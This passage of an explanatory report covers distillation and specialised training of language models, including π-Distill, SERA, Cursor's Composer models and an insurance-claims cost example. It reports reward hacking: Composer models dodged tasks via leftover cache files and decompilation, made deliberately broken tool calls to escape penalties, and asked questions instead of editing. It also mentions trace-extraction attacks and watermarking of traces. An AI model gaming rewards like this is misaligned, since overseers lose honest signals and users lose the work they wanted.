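| GSM8K, Qwen 1.5B | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| MATH, Llama 1B | 8.2% | 5.3% | 6.5% |
| MATH, Llama 3B | 15.4% | 8.2% | 6.8% |
| MATH, Qwen 1.5B | 44.2% | 13.7% | 10.4% |

Final answers alone were almost useless for training, probably partly because the students learned to answer at once instead of working the problem out. That would hurt them even on problems they could otherwise solve. The experiment also gave the students less to learn from than a developer usually has, because companies that hide their models' traces typically still provide an explanation or summary with the answer.

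*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested that milder case by training students on coding and defensive security work, using either exact reasoning traces or high-level summaries. The students trained on exact traces did better, even after some reinforcement learning.

### Learning from actions alone

An agent's actions are harder to hide than its reasoning, because customers need to see which files it edited or which tools it called. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) introduces π-Distill, a method for learning from these actions. On the calendar bug, the visible record might show that the teacher ran one function on a test date and then edited that function, but not why.

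In π-Distill, the student works out its own reasons. One model plays two roles. As the teacher, $\pi_T$, it gets the stronger model's actions as a hint and attempts the task with its own reasoning. As the student, $\pi_S$, it has no hint. Training maximises a mixture of two objectives:

$$J = \alpha\,J_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha)\,J_{\text{student}}$$

$$J_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_T}[R(o)] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_S)$$

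$$J_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_T}\!\left[\frac{\pi_S(o)}{\pi_T(o)}\,R(o)\right] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_S)$$

Here $o$ is an attempt by the teacher and $R(o)$ is the reward the environment gives it. The first objective trains the model to use the hint. The second makes the teacher's successful attempts more likely when the model doesn't see the hint. The penalty, with strength $\beta$, keeps the two roles close, which pushes the teacher toward solutions the student could plausibly have found. Because both roles share weights, what the model learns in one can carry over to the other.

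The researchers used DeepSeek-V3.1 as the stronger model. Its reasoning is visible, so they could compare π-Distill with ordinary training on full traces. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen student, which trained on the first two kinds of task but not on the airline tasks:

| Training | Travel planning | Online shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| Rewards only | 27.5% | 23.9% | 6.7% |
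| Actions without reasoning, then rewards | 31.3% | 23.5% | 6.0% |
| Actions with reasoning, then rewards | 32.3% | 29.1% | 8.0% |
| π-Distill, best version on each test | 44.1% | 31.1% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 itself | 45.0% | 51.3% | 40.0% |

On travel planning, π-Distill clearly beat training on the full reasoning and almost matched DeepSeek. In the online shop, its two-point lead is within the variation between runs, and the student remained far below DeepSeek. The table also reports the best of three versions of the method for each test, which slightly inflates its results.

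Hiding the teacher's reasoning hurt the smaller student more. On a set of search tasks outside its training, a 4-billion-parameter model did best when trained on full traces, while an 8-billion-parameter model did better with π-Distill, presumably because a stronger model is better at supplying its own reasons. Hiding traces therefore makes distillation harder but doesn't prevent it, at least for a developer that has a capable model and an environment to train it in, the two things Lambert and Millidge say matter most.

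### Defences and their costs

OpenAI treats distillation as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* warns that a model's protected reasoning can contain information withheld from its answer and help others reproduce the model's abilities. *Adversarial Distillation*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, adds that a copy may have the original's abilities without its safety measures.

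OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes the company's response, which combines model training, safeguards on individual requests, detection of coordinated campaigns and enforcement. In an internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

A provider can also make its outputs less useful for training. The US agencies recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers, though this would also affect honest customers suspected by mistake. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes how the teacher picks its tokens so that students learn less from its traces. Ma and colleagues found that this method lowered the teacher's own accuracy and often produced unnatural text. Their own method used a much larger model to rewrite the teacher's outputs. It raised the teacher's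 accuracy by about 3 points on GSM8K and 22 on MATH because the larger model corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. However, they tested students only after fine-tuning, and *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* found that such protection may not last once students go on to reinforcement learning.

Ma and colleagues also tried to make copying detectable by planting a secret association in a tenth of the traces. A provider could later test a suspected student for this association by asking it questions. With 20 questions, they identified at least 99% of the students trained on those traces, and false alarms occurred in at most 2% of tests.

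Hiding the reasoning also hurts ordinary customers. O'Shei argues that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them to notice when an agent is going wrong, ideally before it does something destructive.

### Terms of use and open-weight teachers

Distillation is not in itself illegal. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's require permission for it. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each judged that the Chinese companies' use of their models breached their contractual terms. US officials have warned China that some of this use could amount to theft of intellectual property.

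Such terms have existed for years, and developers have not always followed them. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls distillation from closed models a long-standing grey area and reports that Elon Musk's company xAI had distilled from OpenAI's models. According to Lambert, academics and small developers worried about the rules in 2022 and 2023, but no provider had acted against either group by early 2026.

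A developer can avoid these restrictions by distilling an open-weight model whose licence permits it. The developer can also see such a teacher's full reasoning and the token probabilities that on-policy distillation needs. Nvidia distilled its latest Nemotron models largely from Chinese open-weight models, and the Olmo models learned from a mixture of open and closed ones. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers are also building products directly on Chinese models.

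Closed providers gain less from hiding their models' reasoning because rivals can learn from open-weight models instead. A developer that lost all access to Claude and GPT could still learn from K3.1 Pro, which was about three months behind the best public model in December 2026. If the US agencies are right about how Moonshot trained its models, that developer would also be learning indirectly from Claude.

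## How should a specialised system be trained?

A model for one kind of work doesn't have to match the leading models at everything else. A company can distil a stronger model on its own material, train a model on rewards in its own software, or skip training and put its records in a frontier model's prompt. The best choice depends on how much the company's private knowledge matters, whether a program can check the work, and how serious a mistake would be.

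### Learning one codebase

Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, set out to make distillation on a single codebase cheap enough for a small team. Most of them work at the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit. Earlier methods usually planted bugs in a project and ran its tests to check the teacher's fixes, so they worked only on projects with good tests. SERA replaces the tests with two attempts by the teacher at the same change:

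1. A program picks a function from the codebase and one of 51 kinds of problem, and tells the teacher that the function has this problem. The choice is random, so the teacher often tidies or documents code instead of fixing a bug.
2. The teacher writes a description of its change, in the style that engineers use for their colleagues.
3. The teacher starts again from the original code with only the description, and tries to make the same change.
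4. A program compares the two patches line by line.

If $P_1$ is the set of changed lines in the original patch and $P_2$ the set in the repeat, the score is

$$r = \frac{|P_2 \cap P_1|}{|P_1|}$$

If the original changed ten lines and the repeat contains six of them, $r$ is 0.6.

This check measures whether the teacher agrees with itself, so it could miss a mistake that the teacher makes twice. But students trained on up to 7,400 trajectories from many projects did about equally well whatever value of $r$ the researchers required, including zero. Shen and colleagues suspect that students at this stage mostly learn how to find their way around code and turn a request into an edit, which they can also learn from a wrong patch. Removing the teacher's reasoning from the trajectories had a much larger effect, lowering a student's score on SWE-bench Verified from 41.0% to 23.0%.

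They tested the method on the three projects with the most tasks in that benchmark: Django, for building websites, Sympy, for algebra, and Sphinx, for documentation. The teacher was GLM-4.5-Air, with 110 billion parameters, and the students started as Qwen3-32B. Each specialised student trained on 8,000 trajectories from one project, at a cost of about $1,300. The token limits in this table apply to the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once:

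| | Django (231 tasks) | Sympy (75 tasks) | Sphinx (44 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 32,000 tokens | 51.2% | 48.9% | 43.5% |
| Specialised student, 32,000 tokens | 52.2% | 51.1% | 37.1% |
| Student trained on general data, 32,000 tokens | 45.6% | 48.9% | not reported |
| Teacher, 64,000 tokens | 58.6% | 56.0% | 48.9% |
| Specialised student, 64,000 tokens | 56.6% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

With the smaller window, the student beat its teacher by about two tasks each on Django and Sympy, and lost by about three on Sphinx. Shen and colleagues have low confidence that the student matched its teacher, because the difference is small compared with the variation between runs. They also tried three filter settings for each project's trajectories, and the table shows the best result for each project. Without a filter, the student scored below the teacher on all three projects.

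The benefit of training on the target project is better established. On Django, the specialised student reached the teacher's level after 8,000 trajectories, while a student trained on general coding data still had not reached it after 16,000. On Sympy, however, 10,000 general trajectories were enough to match the teacher.

### Remembering instead of reading

Shen and colleagues attribute this to the student holding knowledge of the project in its weights, while the teacher has to read the code again for every task. On the calendar bug, a teacher with room for 32,000 tokens might use 15,000 to find out how the program stores dates. A student trained on thousands of tasks in the same code might open the right file at once and have more room left for the fix.

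A student trained on its teacher's trajectories can exceed the teacher because the trajectories contain facts about the project as well as the teacher's habits. The teacher does not retain those facts after each task, but training on its last 8,000 tasks can build them into the student.

Doubling the context window raised the teacher's scores by 5 to 7 points, while the student gained 4 points on Django and scored lower on the other two projects. A larger gain for the teacher is expected if the student outperforms it because the teacher's context window is too small. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to the student's training, which used at most 32,000 tokens at a time. Both explanations fit the results, and telling them apart would require training a student with the larger window.

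It is also unclear how far the result extends to private code. All three projects are public, so Qwen3-32B had probably been trained on their code already. A student might gain more from code that is new to it, because it has more to learn, or less, because it has no earlier training on that code to build on. The researchers had no private test tasks, so they could not check.

A better general model can also help more than specialisation. With the smaller window, the newer GLM-4.6 scored 60.8% on all of SWE-bench Verified, ten points above GLM-4.5-Air. Shen and colleagues expect a student's lead over its teacher to stay modest, and think upgrading the teacher eventually becomes more efficient than generating more data.

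The method is cheap, but its full cost is more than $1,300. The researchers chose each project's 8,000 trajectories from at least 46,000, which would cost about $6,000 to generate at their estimate of 13 cents each on rented processors. The finished student also needs a large processor. Keeping one running costs about $1,460 a month at the paper's price of $2 an hour, which is more than the training cost.

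Reinforcement learning costs much more than distillation for a similar score. SkyRL-Agent, which another group trained with rewards from the same Qwen model, reached 39.4% on SWE-bench Verified for about $9,200. A student trained on 3,000 general SERA trajectories reached 39.7% for about $560. The second figure excludes the cost of creating the teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, which is fair for a developer who can download it. But the comparison applies only to skills that some available teacher already has.

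### A model trained in its own product

SERA's students learned to work in a research scaffold. When run in Claude Code, a commercial scaffold, they sometimes called a "submit" tool that doesn't exist there. Cursor avoided such mismatches by training its Composer models in copies of its own coding editor.

According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started from Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, and trained it on a large collection of code. It then had the model attempt coding tasks with the tools that customers' agents use. The rewards favoured code that was correct, concise and consistent with good engineering practice.

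Cursor tests its models on CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' sessions. The requests are short and often vague. A typical solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench. These are the results on CursorBench and two public tests:

| Test | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's scaffold | Kimi K2.5, developer's own figure | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | none | 61.3% |
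| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 50.8% | 61.7% |

On CursorBench, Composer 2 beat Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2%) but not GPT-5.4 (63.9%). On SWE-bench Multilingual, it scored less than a point above the result Moonshot reports for the original model, so much of the gain on that benchmark may come from learning to use Cursor's tools. Cursor designed both CursorBench and the training tasks to resemble its users' work, so CursorBench is a sensible test of how well a model does that work but a poor measure of general programming skill.

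During reinforcement learning, the model's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose. Cursor takes this as evidence that the rewards did more than make existing solutions more reliable. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can do more than that. The rewards also led the model at times to write long reasoning in code comments, or to use only the command line. Cursor watched for such behaviour during training and added rewards to correct it.

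Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a successor built on the same Kimi model and trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In some of these tasks, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it so that the tests pass again. The model found ways to avoid the work, in one case by recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another by decompiling Java bytecode to reconstruct the interface of another developer's software.

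Composer 2.5 also learned from a teacher, which was the same model with a hint. If one of several hundred commands calls a tool that doesn't exist, the reward for the whole attempt hardly reflects the error. To correct such an error, Cursor inserted a list of the available tools just before it, recorded how the list changed the model's token probabilities, and trained the model without the list towards those probabilities for that turn only.

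### Rewards from live users

A simulated editor can reproduce the computer but not the person giving the instructions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trained on its customers' reactions instead. In a cycle of about five hours, the company releases a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, checks it on CursorBench and other tests, and releases it again.

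In a trial with Composer 1.5, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The model also responded 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, and Cursor measured them itself, but they come from customer use rather than a benchmark.

The model also learned to exploit gaps in the rewards. Cursor had been discarding any example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail and so avoided the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because the rewards could not penalise code it had not written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it calculated the rewards.

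Few companies could copy this method. Each cycle uses billions of tokens of customer interactions, and the rewards are so noisy that smaller batches would show little progress. A business with a few hundred users would need a long time to collect enough data for each update.

Another coding product combined engineers' records with rewards. In *KAT-Coder Technical Report*, Zhan, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a model for the Chinese technology company Kuaishou on about 20 billion tokens of code changes and discussions from GitHub, along with generated reasoning and simulated agent sessions. They then fine-tuned it on more than a million examples and used reinforcement learning. It scored 73.4% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 72.7% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The report gives scores only for the finished model, so it does not show how much the engineers' records contributed.

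### What a cheaper model is worth

Composer's clearest advantage is its price. Cursor published these results on a later version of CursorBench, as they stood in July 2026. The words after the other models' names are settings for how much work they put into each task:

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Max | 72.9% | $18.02 |
| Claude Fable 5, Medium | 69.8% | $8.27 |
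| GPT-5.5, Extra High | 64.3% | $4.37 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | $0.55 |

Whether the better model is worth its price depends on what a failure costs. If models A and B cost $c_A$ and $c_B$ per task and succeed with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the more expensive model A is worth paying for when a failure costs more than

$$\frac{c_A - c_B}{p_A - p_B}$$

For Fable 5 at its highest setting and Composer 2.5, this is $17.47 / 0.097, or about $180. A developer who loses half an hour to a failed task should probably use Composer, but a company where a faulty patch can stop payments for an afternoon should use Fable.

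Outside measurements also suggest that Composer 2.5 is good value. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked it third on its index of coding agents and second on cost per task. In Cursor's own audit of SWE-bench Pro, however, Composer ended up 19 points behind Opus 4.8 Max.

*How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital's introduction to an interview with one of Composer's developers, argues that because a model's weights have finite capacity, using all of it for software engineering should make the model better at that work and cheaper to run. The results support the claim about cost more than the claim about quality. In the March report, Composer 2 was 2.6 points behind the best model on CursorBench. By July, after another round of training, Composer 2.5 was 9.7 points behind. The two versions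 of the test differ, but new general models had clearly raised the standard.

Cursor has since also turned to scale. In May it was already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much computation. In August, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had bought it and gave access to more processors as a main benefit. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product was renamed Grok Build at the end of November. It kept its scaffold.

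### A new language and a finance model

Outside software, two companies have published results for narrow skills, and both have a commercial interest in them. Together AI's *Distilling Kimi-K3.1-Pro into Qwen3.8-27B* promotes the company's training service. The small Qwen model answered in Thai when users asked for Lao, a related language. After distillation from Kimi K3.1 Pro, its Lao translations reached 93% of the teacher's score, and it could still use Thai. As expected, the student did not exceed its teacher. Plain distillation was a good choice here because the teacher had a skill the student lacked, and the company wanted a cheaper model with that skill.

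CTGT, which sells AI systems to financial companies, found that it didn't need a stronger teacher. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) compares two versions of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, both trained on financial reasoning. One learned from text written by the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash. The other received hints about its mistakes and trained on its corrected answers. The two versions scored the same in every pair of training runs, so the original model probably already had most of the necessary ability.

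The self-taught version scored 83.6% on the FinanceReasoning test, compared with 81.9% for Kimi K3, at a 160th of the cost per question. Every model was limited to 8,000 tokens per answer. This may have hurt models that reason at length, so a higher limit could change the ranking. A small change in the limit would not remove the cost advantage.

Yu and colleagues mainly tested whether a student would inherit DeepSeek's political censorship, a worry for American banks. They asked the models matched questions, such as what caused the famine of China's Great Leap Forward and what caused the Soviet famine in Ukraine, and had four other models score the answers for censorship. DeepSeek's answers were 45 points more censored on the Chinese subjects. The student's gap was −1.4 points, compared with 0.4 for the original model, a difference that could be due to chance. A student can evidently be trained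 on a teacher's financial reasoning without picking up its politics, though the experiment tested only one teacher and one kind of unwanted behaviour.

### An insurance-claims system

Suppose an insurer wants a system to decide 100,000 claims a year for water damage in homes. The system reads each claim and the customer's policy, then recommends a payment or a refusal. The figures in this example are invented.

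The insurer should begin by testing a frontier model without any further training. To do this, the insurer needs a standard, such as agreeing with a panel of senior adjusters on 95% of claims, and a set of recent claims for the panel to decide afresh. Five hundred claims would be too few, because a two-point difference between systems would be only ten claims. With 2,000 claims, the insurer finds that a frontier model agrees with the panel on 88% of them.

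Next, the company can test whether its private records contain information the model lacks. It adds its claims manual to the prompt, along with the ten most similar past claims and the adjusters' notes on them. Agreement rises to 95%. If agreement had not risen, either the records contained nothing useful or the search had found the wrong ones. An adjuster could find out which by choosing past claims by hand for a sample of the model's mistakes.

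Training on rewards would require a reliable way to check results, and here a program can check only some of them. It can confirm that the policy was in force and that the payment is within the limit, but not whether a pipe burst overnight, which the policy covers, or leaked for months, which it doesn't. Past payments are an imperfect standard because adjusters make mistakes. Complaints arrive months later, and mostly from customers whose claims the insurer refused, so a model rewarded for avoiding complaints would learn to pay too much. If the model could also send claims to an adjuster without penalty, it might send every hard one, much as Composer learned to ask questions instead of editing.

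The insurer could still distil the frontier model's decisions, made with the records in the prompt, into a small student. An open-weight teacher with a suitable licence would avoid the restrictions in closed providers' terms. Suppose that a wrong decision costs $200 on average, in overpayments, appeals and staff time. The yearly costs might be:

| Option | Correct | Staff and training | Running cost per claim | Cost of mistakes | Total |
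|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, claim and policy only | 88% | $50,000 | $0.40 | $2.4 million | $2.49 million |
| Frontier model with records | 95% | $80,000 | $1.00 | $1.0 million | $1.18 million |
| Distilled student | 93% | $200,000 | $0.10 | $1.4 million | $1.61 million |
| Distilled student, then rewards | 94% | $500,000 | $0.10 | $1.2 million | $1.71 million |

The frontier model with records costs the least overall and is the only option that meets the standard. The distilled student saves 90 cents a claim but makes two more mistakes in every hundred. By the formula above, the student is worthwhile only if a mistake costs less than $45, and the cost of training lowers that threshold further.

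Not training a model has other advantages. If the insurer changes its rules after a flood, it can edit the manual the same day, whereas a student would need new examples and another round of training. When a better frontier model appears, the insurer can rerun the 2,000 test claims and switch. It can also supply its records immediately in a prompt. Shen and colleagues argue that a company that doesn't train its own model would wait many months for a provider to include its data in a new one, but this applies only to knowledge in the weights.

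They also point out that some companies can't send their data to an outside provider, which could apply to claims that contain medical details. That is a reason for the insurer to run a model on its own computers, but not necessarily to train one, because an open-weight model can also read the records in its prompt.

Training would be the better choice if the prompt could not convey what the adjusters know. If the records raised the frontier model's accuracy only to 90%, while a student trained on many years of claims reached 93%, the student would make 3,000 fewer mistakes a year. At $200 each, that would save $600,000, more than the extra $120,000 for staff and training.

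The distilled student would also be better for frequent work where mistakes cost little. Suppose the insurer has to sort a million incoming documents a year, with the same accuracy and prices as in the table, but a mistake costs only $1 because a clerk quickly notices it. The frontier model with records would cost $1.13 million a year, and the distilled student would cost $370,000.

On these figures, the insurer should use the frontier model with its records to decide claims, have a program check dates and limits, and train a small student model to sort the documents. It should also keep the adjusters' corrections. They can go straight into the records the model reads, and they would be the best training data if prompting later stopped being enough.
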